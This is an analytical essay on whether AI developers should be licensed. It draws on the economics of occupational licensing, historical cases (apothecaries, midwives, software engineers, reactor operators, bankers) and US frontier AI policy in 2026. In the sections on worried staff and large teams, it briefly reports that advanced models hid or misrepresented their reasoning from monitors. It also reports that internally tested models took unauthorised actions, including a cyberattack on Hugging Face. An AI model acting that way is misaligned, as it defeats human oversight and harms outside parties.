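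The proportion of bad apothecaries matters too. If more than five in eight were good, the average treatment would be worth over £7 and the good ones would stay in the trade without a licensing law. Some patients would overpay for bad treatment, but patients as a group would still get their money's worth. Metzger, who re-examined the theory in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, also concluded that buyers' ignorance alone does not justify a licence.

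When there are many grades of quality, the market can disappear altogether. In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value such a car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or three-quarters of the price. Above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no cars are sold at any price, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

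Akerlof listed licensing as a remedy, along with guarantees, brand names and chains of shops or hotels. He also warned that private institutions of this kind can become concentrations of power "with ill consequences of their own".

In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland found that a minimum standard can make people better off, but that a profession left to set its own standard is likely to set it too high. For example, suppose the town's existing apothecaries are good, are exempt from the new licence and can decide what newcomers must do to get one. If the requirements add £1 to a newcomer's cost, newcomers will enter as soon as the price passes £8, so the price settles there and the existing apothecaries make £1 on each treatment. If the requirements add £3, the price can rise to £10. The existing apothecaries then make £3, and patients gain nothing. The 1815 Act gave established practitioners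 this kind of exemption, although Parliament, not the Society, set the length of the apprenticeship.

Jonathan Berk, a finance professor, has a more fundamental objection (Stanford GSB, 2018). He argues that the presence of charlatans lowers prices, which already compensates customers for the risk, and that standards that force charlatans out reduce competition and raise prices. In the example, patients left with bad apothecaries pay no more than £2 for a treatment worth £2, and competition could bring the price down towards £1. This is a good argument where customers know the average risk and can recover from a bad result. It is much weaker for medicine, because a lower price can't compensate a patient who dies from the treatment.

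### Harm to people who bought nothing

The argument so far has concerned buyers who get less than they paid for, but the gravest risks from frontier AI would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing. If a terrorist used an AI model to help make a biological weapon, he would get what he paid for and other people would be harmed.

Better information would not solve this problem. Suppose a service is worth £10 to the customer, costs £7 to provide, and does £5 of harm, on average, to strangers. The customer and the seller share a gain of £3, but the strangers lose £5, so society is £2 worse off. The customer may understand the service perfectly and still buy it. A certificate of the seller's skill would not stop the sale, and might encourage it.

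Many existing licences protect strangers. A lorry driver must pass a road test mainly for the sake of other road users, and the firm that hires him may care more about his speed. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) gives the example of construction, where passers-by bear some of the risk and customers may therefore pay for less safety than society wants. Frye finds most defences of licensing weak in *What Could Justify Occupational Licensing Requirements?* He thinks the most promising is that some work must meet a minimum standard because society could not accept the effects of going without it.

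A licence for AI engineers would therefore have to do more than test their competence. A skilled engineer can build a more dangerous system than an unskilled one can, and her employer may be pleased with it. The licence would have to oblige her to protect outsiders, for instance by refusing to skip a safety test even when neither her employer nor its customers wanted to pay for it. Someone would also have to check that she did, since the people at risk may not know that the system exists.

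### Wages, jobs and prices

About one in five working Americans holds an occupational licence. Each state decides which occupations to license, so researchers can compare people who do the same job under different rules. Texas licenses opticians, for example, and Louisiana does not.

Kleiner and Soltas used survey answers from 624,723 workers between 2015 and 2018. They compared each occupation in a state with the same occupation in other states, and with other occupations in the same state. They left out occupations that every state licenses. Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed had these effects:

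- Hourly wages rose by 15 per cent.
- Hours per worker rose by 3 per cent.
- The number of people in the occupation fell by 29 per cent.

Higher wages might be worth paying for a better service. Kleiner and Soltas had no direct measure of quality, so they inferred its value from what customers spent. If licensing had improved a service by more than it raised the price, total spending should have risen, but it fell. For customers, the improvement made up for only 80 per cent of the price increase. Workers lost more, because higher wages repaid only about 60 per cent of what the required training cost them. Overall, licensing reduced the benefit that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12 per cent, and workers bore 70 per cent of the loss.

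If existing workers are exempt, these losses fall on people who enter the occupation after the law changes. Kleiner and Soltas note that this fits with how often established workers support licensing.

The estimates are probably a little too large, because many licensed people reported having no licence in the survey. They are also of little use for judging medical licensing, because every state licenses doctors and there is no unlicensed state to compare. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers valued licensing more in occupations that more states licensed. If that pattern extends to occupations that every state licenses, licensing doctors and lawyers does more good than harm. But this is an extrapolation, and states may have licensed the occupations where licensing was most useful.

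A bigger limitation for AI is that Kleiner and Soltas base their whole calculation on what customers will pay and explicitly assume that nobody else gets hurt. Their result is good evidence against licensing one more harmless trade, but it cannot show whether licensing would do more good than harm in an occupation whose mistakes could kill strangers.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

Deaths are a more direct test than spending. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied the first American laws that required midwives to hold a licence. Twenty-two states and at least a dozen towns and cities passed such laws between 1900 and 1940. The period suits the question because anyone could work as a midwife before these laws, and at the start of the century most women gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife. If licensing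 improved midwives' work, fewer mothers should have died.

Licensing midwives protected mothers. After a state began licensing them, deaths from pregnancy and childbirth fell by about 7 to 8 per cent relative to states that did not. The average was about 650 deaths per 100,000 live births, so this was a fall of roughly 50. Midwives attended only about 40 per cent of births before the First World War. If that share did not change and the whole improvement came from their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18 per cent.

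Hygiene was improving everywhere in these years, and it may have improved faster in states that licensed midwives. Anderson and colleagues checked this by looking at deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unconnected with childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced. The licensing laws had no detectable effect on either. The laws also did not coincide with a faster move to hospital births in the states with usable figures.

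Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by about 5 per cent even in the states with the mildest rules, where a woman could often qualify after basic instruction from a public health nurse. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence and held no examination, while California, Washington and Wisconsin required both a diploma from a school of midwifery and an examination. The fall looked larger in states that required a diploma, but the difference could be chance. There was no sign that the laws reduced the number of professional midwives, although the census missed many of the untrained women who helped at a few births a year.

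The benefit was concentrated in towns, where deaths fell by about 9 per cent. In the countryside the estimated fall was under 4 per cent, and the true figure might have been zero. Historians of midwifery report that officials enforced the laws much more strictly in towns. The Society of Apothecaries brought fewer than seven prosecutions a year for the whole of England and Wales, so its record does not show what serious enforcement could do.

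The politics of midwife licensing resembled those of 1815. Doctors, who competed with midwives for patients, led the campaign. They blamed midwives for puerperal fever, an infection that caused nearly half of maternal deaths, although studies at the time found that mothers died more often under a doctor's care than under a trained midwife's. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwives. Licensing still seems to have saved lives, so a self-interested campaign is a reason to examine a licensing law closely but does not prove that the law is useless.

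Studies of later and stricter rules have mostly found no such benefit. One found that US Air Force recruits who grew up in states with the toughest rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than other recruits, though basic dental work cost more in those states. Most of these studies examined a small tightening of existing rules. The midwifery laws set a minimum where there had been none, which is probably why they achieved more.

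A licence for AI engineers would also start from nothing, so in that respect midwifery is the closer comparison. But a licence can only spread good practice that is already known. The midwives' instructors knew that clean hands prevented infection, and they could list the danger signs that meant a doctor was needed. Nobody has an equally short and reliable list for building frontier AI systems.

### Do customers look for a licence?

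In theory, a licence helps partly by showing customers whom to trust. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether customers use this information, with data on more than a million requests to an American website where people hire painters, decorators, builders and other tradespeople. A customer describes a job, several tradespeople offer a price, and the customer sees each one's reviews. A badge marks those whose licence the website has verified.

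Verification usually took a few days, and the exact time was close to random, which allowed a comparison of the same tradesperson just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge had no detectable effect on the chance of being hired, but a first customer review raised that chance immediately.

A separate survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements had similar results. Fewer than 1 per cent mentioned licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Only 61 per cent were sure the person they hired had a licence, and most of those found out only when they signed the contract. Some customers may have relied on licensing without checking for a licence, because they assumed the law had already kept unlicensed people out.

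Farronato and colleagues compared states with stricter and looser licensing rules for the same kind of work, using a website where tradespeople bid for jobs. Where the rules were stricter, fewer tradespeople bid for each job and prices were higher, but customers did not give better ratings and were no more likely to use the website again. The researchers reached the same conclusion in the published version (2024) and added some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes.

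Reviews can replace a licence when customers soon find out whether the work was good. A homeowner can see that a wall is badly painted, but she may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire ten years later. The study's measures would miss that fire, along with harm to neighbours and very rare mistakes that do great damage. Similarly, thousands of users can report whether an AI model writes good code, but their reviews are almost no help in judging whether it will one day cause a catastrophe.

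### The attempt to license software engineers

The closest precedent for licensing AI developers is the licensing of software engineers, which North American governments have tried in several forms. In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license them. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, describes the scheme as unpopular with software engineers, subject to wide exemptions and rarely enforced.

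The exemptions probably mattered most. American engineering laws typically exempt employees who work on their own company's products. Most programmers at software companies fit this description and could ignore the licence, just as druggists could ignore the Act of 1815. The licence therefore affected mainly people who sold engineering services directly to the public.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for computing professionals, opposed licensing as "premature" and unlikely to make software better or more reliable. The objection was serious. In the apothecary example, examiners can tell good practitioners from bad. When examiners cannot, a licence adds to everyone's costs and screens out the wrong people. Software engineers had no agreed equivalent of anatomy or materia medica for candidates to learn, and their tools changed every few years.

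The ACM's members also had less to gain from licensing than the apothecaries of 1812, who were losing business to druggists and wanted Parliament to keep rivals out. Programmers were in short supply in the late 1990s and had plenty of work, so they had little reason to campaign for a barrier to entry. Without such a campaign, few legislators took up the idea.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the licensing examinations for American engineers, introduced one for software engineers in 2013. The Council held it five times, for a total of 81 people, and discontinued it in April 2019.

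The College of Surgeons' diploma succeeded in the 1820s although it was voluntary, because surgeons wanted its prestige. The software examination had neither prestige nor legal force. Few states were interested in requiring it, and passing it let an engineer do little that she could not do before. Hadley concludes that the experience is a bad sign for licensing AI developers. It does show that a licence with large exemptions will attract few people. But no state made a licence compulsory for most programmers, so the American experience cannot show how a compulsory one would have affected the quality of software.

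Canada relied more on the job title. According to *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023), "software engineer" was a reserved title in every province and territory, although each regulated the work itself under its own law. Engineers Canada, the national body for the provincial regulators, has described regulating the practice as troublesome because software engineering overlaps with ordinary software development. Unlike bridge designers, whose work is plainly distinct, software engineers may write the same programs as software developers, so an employer could usually avoid the restriction by changing an employee's job title.

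In late 2023, Alberta's legislature changed the law so that people in the technology industry could call themselves software engineers without a licence. The province's engineering regulator had gone to court to stop a software company from using the title for unlicensed employees, and lost. Technology companies had complained that the restriction made it harder to recruit against American firms, which used the title freely. The title had seldom determined who could write software in Alberta, so it is hard to identify any protection the public lost.

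## How would a licence for AI engineers work?

The software licences that failed in North America tested whether an engineer was competent. Recent proposals to license AI engineers are also meant to let an engineer refuse a dangerous instruction without ruining her career. The idea comes from medicine, where a hospital cannot simply order a doctor to mistreat a patient.

### A profession modelled on medicine

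The most detailed plan is in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. Sharma argues that harmful AI comes from engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. In the rush to build AI tools for covid-19, for example, developers produced hundreds within months, and hospitals used some on patients. Researchers who later examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use.

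Under this plan, nobody in the United States could build a commercial AI product without an occupational licence. Sharma describes how the profession would develop:

1. Universities would add compulsory courses in safety, security and ethics to their AI degrees. Very few require them now.
2. Congress would create a single federal licensing board, with members of the public on it as well as engineers.
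3. The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but the board would have to settle whether collecting the data or testing the result did too.
4. The board and the professional associations would write binding technical and ethical standards.
5. Tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public. Penalties would range from extra training to loss of the licence.

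Engineers would also owe a duty to strangers, who could sue for malpractice if the engineers' systems harmed them. Professionals cannot escape this duty by contract, so it would protect some people whom an ordinary customer agreement does not cover.

Sharma's board could revise its definition whenever the work changed, whereas Parliament in 1815 left the courts to settle the definition case by case. The standards would be harder to keep current. Sharma would model them on the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing, testing in the field and opening to public comment. Frontier developers replace their AI models several times in that period, so AI standards would have to be much shorter or much quicker to write.

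Academic research and contributions to open-source projects would not need a licence. Sharma compares them to laboratory research by physicians, which does not count as practising medicine. The comparison is weak for a volunteer group that publishes a powerful open-weight model, because the public can use the model the same day.

Sharma accepts that professions, including American doctors, have used licensing to protect themselves. The doctors had legislatures write standards of care into statute, which patients could not challenge and medicine soon outgrew. Their licensing boards lacked the staff and money to discipline bad doctors, and made rules that kept doctors scarce. To avoid these problems, Congress would leave the standards to the profession, fund the board properly and open its disciplinary work to the public. The board would have equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers.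 The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, could act against a board that shut out newcomers, and could also take over enforcing the standards. Having the Commission enforce them would probably do the most good, but the profession would then no longer police itself, and self-policing is much of the plan's appeal.

### An architect who signs

Licensing every engineer may be unnecessary if one person has to approve the product. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, suggested a new profession of "AI Architect", whose members would certify AI products much as a chartered civil engineer certifies a structure. Under the scheme in their later paper with Nallur, the law would require an architect's signature on certain AI systems. Other programmers could work without a licence.

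The architect would check the work at several points, from the choice of data to the system's first use, and again after any substantial change. If she failed in her duty, her professional body could discipline her, and a court could strike her off. People harmed by the system could sue her for negligence, so she would have to carry insurance. NiFhaolain and colleagues found that Ireland regulates 229 professions and requires insurance for 69 of them, all in work that affects people's health, safety or rights. Insurance would make sense for a system that wrongly turned down mortgages, but no policy an individual could buy would cover a catastrophe.

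Under the proposal, the requirement would apply first to government purchases. If every AI system sold to the state needed an architect's signature, companies would have a reason to hire architects before the law required them elsewhere.

Two earlier papers had already recommended licensing. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, thought it odd that governments license professionals but not the people who build machines to replace their judgement. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, argued that engineers could not behave ethically while it might cost them their jobs. The four proposals would cover different people:

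| Proposal | Who would need a licence | Who could work without one |
|---|---|---|
| Mittelstadt | At first, people building high-risk systems or systems for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police | Most other developers |
| Strümke and colleagues | Everyone developing medium- or high-risk systems | People working on low-risk systems |
| NiFhaolain and colleagues | The architect who signs | Everyone else on the team |
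| Sharma | Engineers building commercial products | Academic researchers and open-source contributors |

### Why an engineer could refuse

Strümke and colleagues describe a company building a tool to guide hiring decisions. Its engineers discover that the tool discriminates against minorities, and that correcting this would make it perform less well. They tell their managers, who are indifferent and may threaten to replace them. Society would be better off if every engineer refused to continue, but each has a strong reason not to refuse. Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma, and say that engineers often approach them at conferences to ask whether to risk their jobs in such cases.

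A licence is supposed to change the engineer's choice in three ways. Her duty to the public would outrank her duty to her employer, as it already does for a solicitor employed by a company. Her employer could not lawfully dismiss her for doing that duty. Anyone hired to replace her would have to follow the same rules or risk losing the right to work, so the company would gain little from dismissing her.

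To be effective, a licence would need to threaten an engineer's livelihood. Mittelstadt cites a review of many studies which found that having a code of ethics made no detectable difference to how people behaved at work. Codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. The Association for Computing Machinery has a code, but the most it can do to members who break it is expel them, and they can still write software.

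Protection from dismissal is limited. NiFhaolain and colleagues say that an architect could claim wrongful dismissal, but in Britain and Ireland such claims usually lead to compensation rather than reinstatement. A company could also keep a difficult architect in her post but give the important work to someone else.

The replacements would have to be very reliable too. If a company has ten engineers who could lawfully approve a model, and each would independently refuse an improper request nine times out of ten, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each would have to refuse 99 times out of 100. The mechanism might be stronger than this calculation suggests, because a company that asked ten people would leave plenty of evidence. A rule that every refusal must be reported to the regulator would make it harder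 still to keep asking.

Companies face the same dilemma, since a firm that holds back may lose business to one that does not. Strümke and colleagues think that binding engineers to the rules would solve this too, because no firm could find anyone to do the forbidden work. This would work only among firms whose engineers all came under the rules.

A dispute over military AI in early 2026 showed how quickly a rival can step in when an AI developer refuses a request. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Engadget, a technology news site, reported that more than 450 people, mostly Google employees, had signed a letter urging Google and OpenAI to also refuse. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the department cut its use of Anthropic's models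 and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left the military a lot of discretion.

A common professional code might have stopped engineers at the second company from doing the work that engineers at the first had refused to do. But the engineers would first have had to agree that the work was wrong, and the government that wanted it done would also have backed their licence.

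Automation could weaken refusal further. An engineer has power over her employer only while the company needs her, and if AI systems can do her work, it does not need a licensed replacement. Automation would weaken the architect's signature less, because the law would still require a qualified person to sign, however little of the work people had done.

### What it would offer worried staff

Many people at frontier developers already have the doubts that these proposals assume. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models were safe to release publicly. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also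 feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

A licensed engineer whose signature was required for a release could refuse to sign and keep her job. But she would need a professional standard to justify her refusal. If the standard prohibited releasing a model without evidence that people can control it, her position would be strong. If the standard did not cover the question, she would have only her own opinion, and her colleagues disagree about what to do. A licence could help only after the profession had settled the argument that these companies are now having.

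Sharma's plan also might not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, since it licenses people to build commercial products. Mills reports that the companies are debating whether to reserve their future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally have indeed taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. A licensing rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the attack. The AI Architect proposal would do better, because the architect would have to approve work during development.

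Even that might not satisfy people who object to companies racing to build AI at all. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on how to train models. He accused his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two senior Anthropic researchers publicly confirmed some of what he said. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A licence might have let Coxon refuse to work on a particular training run without resigning, but it would not have let him stop the race.

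Sharma expects licensed engineers to restrain companies that put profit first, but some leaders of frontier developers are asking for restraint themselves. In July 2026 employees of several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people signed within days, and describes a growing consensus that no company could realistically slow down alone. The leaders who signed already have the authority to restrain their own companies. They want their competitors to face the same limits, which a licence could achieve only if it covered all of them.

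### Employers and large teams

Mittelstadt recommended licensing but doubted that it would be enough. Developers will always be constrained by the organisations that employ them, and codes for individuals make it easy to blame an unethical engineer for an unethical business. He therefore wanted AI ethics to deal with companies and their business models as well.

Sharma argues that a licence changes what an employer can demand. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, if the AI engineering profession decided that publishing highly capable open-weight models was against the public interest, Meta could not make its engineers do it. Employers would also probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give them a financial reason not to press engineers to breach professional standards.

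This is a good answer for specific acts that a standard forbids, but it is less convincing for decisions about how much to spend on safety, how fast to grow or which market to enter. No individual engineer makes those decisions, and a company can make safe work impossible without giving an improper order. Strümke and colleagues recognise this limit and say that governments must regulate the companies too.

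The size of the teams creates a separate difficulty. A surgeon usually knows which patient she has harmed, but when an AI system goes wrong, investigators can rarely trace the fault to one person or one action. People from many disciplines and countries build the system together, and Mittelstadt points out that nobody may understand the whole of it.

Sharma replies with a case from civil engineering. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to the design, assuming that the person in charge of that part would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer who puts their seal on the final design is responsible for every part of it. Sharma would likewise make whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, including the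 data and the safety testing.

The rule is useful because it stops team members from each assuming that someone else has checked. But nobody can yet calculate whether a frontier model is safe, as a structural engineer can calculate whether a joint will hold. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresent it. An honest signatory could confirm that the company had run the required tests and reported the results accurately, but she could not guarantee that the model was safe, so it would be unfair to end her career because the model turned out to be unsafe.

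### Standards the field has not agreed

Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, doubts that AI work is ready to be treated as a profession. His paper *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) starts with how courts decide whether someone was careless. In an ordinary case, a jury asks what a reasonable person would have done, and can find that a whole industry's habits were not good enough. In a case against a doctor, the jury asks whether she departed from the accepted customs of her profession. A doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of her colleagues still meets that standard.

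Choi thinks an occupation should get this special treatment only if it meets three conditions:

- The science is uncertain, so the work depends heavily on judgement.
- Some bad outcomes are unavoidable, even for competent people.
- Society needs the service anyway.

AI clearly meets the condition on bad outcomes. It partly meets the condition on judgement, because engineers choose a model's structure, its data and some initial settings largely by trial and error, and an automatic process then does the rest. In 2024 Choi did not think society needed AI the way it needs medicine, so he preferred strict liability for the time being. This would make developers pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. American law once took a similar approach to aviation, when flying was dangerous and few people depended on it.

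The claim that AI is not essential is weaker now that many more people and businesses rely on it. He also asked whether society should trust an occupation to govern itself when many of its leaders believe that self-government cannot work. That doubt has become stronger, because the leaders who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the government to act.

Sharma sees the lack of agreed standards as a reason to create a profession, because a profession would force engineers to pool what they know. Medicine has never had complete standards either, and doctors sometimes prescribe drugs without knowing why they work. A profession can still forbid the worst conduct while its members argue about the rest. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi similarly calls for a list of the worst practices in AI, like those that already exist for cybersecurity. He also sees some chance of wider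 agreement, since the field is small and commercial developers use broadly similar methods.

Much of this disagreement is about who should pay after an accident, while a licence mainly controls who may do the work. A country could have both strict liability and licensed engineers. It also doesn't need a licence to create a duty to the public. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, points out that frontier developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone they foreseeably put at risk. A licence would add a personal duty that followed the engineer from job to job.

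The professional standard could even weaken an engineer's ability to refuse. Sharma likes it because it protects careful engineers who hold minority views. But if a respectable minority thinks a risky release is acceptable, the company can ask a member of that minority to approve it. On Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, a review of Choi's article adds that people harmed by AI might find it easier to win compensation under the ordinary standard of reasonable care. A licence meant to help engineers refuse would work better if it set a few fixed prohibitions than if it generally deferred to what engineers usually do.

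### Licensing the company and named people together

Some industries require permission for both the company and the individual. The people who run American nuclear reactors and British banks work under such rules, although the permission comes from a public regulator rather than a professional body.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each nuclear plant, and it also licenses each operator after a written examination and a practical test. The company may not let anyone without a licence work the controls, and a senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. Standards endorsed by the commission give operators the authority to shut the reactor down if they think it is unsafe. Unlike the portable licence that Sharma wants, an operator's licence ends if the operator leaves the company.

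Licensed reactor operators have still made serious mistakes. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they cut back the emergency cooling water because they misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in their licensing examinations. Their training had met the official standard but had not prepared them for this kind of accident. The industry later made much more use of simulators, which let operators practise for emergencies.

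The double system does let the regulator act against everyone responsible. In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. It fined both the company, $1.25 million, and individual operators. The reactors stayed shut for about two years. Nobody can say how many accidents operator licensing has prevented, because no American power company runs reactors without it.

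British banking regulation focuses mainly on senior managers. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by saying they did not know what was happening or that decisions had been collective. Since March 2016, a bank has needed the regulators' approval for each of its most senior managers, as well as permission to operate. A written statement sets out what each manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks the rules, the regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but only if they show that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank itself must check every year that less senior staff who could do serious damage are fit for their jobs.

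A failure at the British bank TSB is a close parallel to a bad AI release. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the main supplier was prepared. Thousands of people had worked on the move, but the rules let regulators hold one senior manager responsible for a specific failure. However, his fine came five years after the move and was small for someone in his position.

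The rules did less to protect people who speak up. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job.

When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, reviewed the system in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms that replied said it had had a positive effect on how people behaved. But they were answering their own regulator, and the survey could not show whether banks had become safer. Regulators have rarely fined senior managers under the rules, which could mean that managers are more careful or that cases are hard to prove. The system is also expensive to run, and in July 2025 the government proposed to halve the burden on firms.

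For frontier AI, the banking version answers Mittelstadt's objection better than a licence for engineers alone. The regulator would have on file the names of the few executives who decide when to start a training run, let staff use a new model or release it to the public. Engineers could still need individual approval for the safety tests, as reactor operators do for the controls. If an engineer refused to sign, the company would break the terms of its own licence by going ahead, even if it dismissed her.

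Sharma objects to licensing companies because it tends to help the biggest ones and leaves engineers dependent on them. These effects would matter a lot in most of the software industry, but less in frontier AI development, where the cost of computing already keeps out nearly everyone.

A reactor operator also has written limits on temperature, pressure and cooling, and must shut the reactor down when it goes outside them. Frontier developers have no agreed equivalent. Until they do, the people named on a licence would probably have to rely on limits their own companies had written.

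## How close is the law today to licensing AI developers?

American law does not require the people or companies that build frontier AI to hold a licence. But since June 2026, the federal government has in practice decided when two developers could offer some of their models to the public. Members of Congress have responded with several bills, one of which would create a true approval process for models. None of the bills would license individual engineers.

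### The calls for a licence in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards.

That July, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out the reasoning in the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that nobody can reliably prevent the misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly through theft, copying or publication. Punishing a company afterwards may therefore come too late. They suggested that governments might license the release of frontier models, and perhaps their training.

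In September Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify, published a framework for licensing AI companies. An independent body would license those that built advanced general-purpose models, or AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. To qualify, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents.

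None of this became law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their largest models and share safety test results, but did not make them wait for permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which the law firm Linklaters describes as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Blumenthal and Hawley tried again in September 2025 with a bill to make developers submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing, but Congress did not pass it.

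### The voluntary framework and the withdrawal of two models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

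Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government would choose together. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models.

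Some people thought the order too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approved of the framework but wanted it made mandatory. According to *AI Regulation in Development*, by the law firm Haug Partners, OpenAI also called for mandatory evaluation, saying the world needed "more than voluntary commitments".

The disclaimer in section 3(c) covered only that section, and section 5 preserved the powers that departments already held by law. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to apply export controls to Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most advanced models. The company had to withdraw both from public use, and they returned on 1 July.

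OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for this. Altman called the restriction "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, that none of these steps amounts to licensing on its own but that together they do, because the government now determines what standard a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products will probably agree to a request. When Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October, in *The Many Open Questions* on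 Lawfare, the framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered.

Some people on the right agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation post, argues that the events of June proved its writer's earlier prediction that the voluntary programme would work as compulsory preapproval. An article on Lawfare attributes the pressure to government purchasing instead. A company that wants federal contracts may have to follow the framework even though no statute or regulation mentions a licence.

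Conner describes the effect on Anthropic and OpenAI accurately. But a company may still legally release a model without asking permission, and two cases in one month are weak evidence of a settled system. An applicant under the 1815 Act also had protections that AI developers lack. He could read the examiners' requirements in a medical journal, and if he failed he could apply again. The NSA's tests, by contrast, are classified. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court. Export controls offer little more protection, because in 2018 Congress exempted most decisions under them from ordinary judicial review.

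A White House group called the SI Force has since asked for more, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

### The bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were under discussion, and Congress had passed none. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

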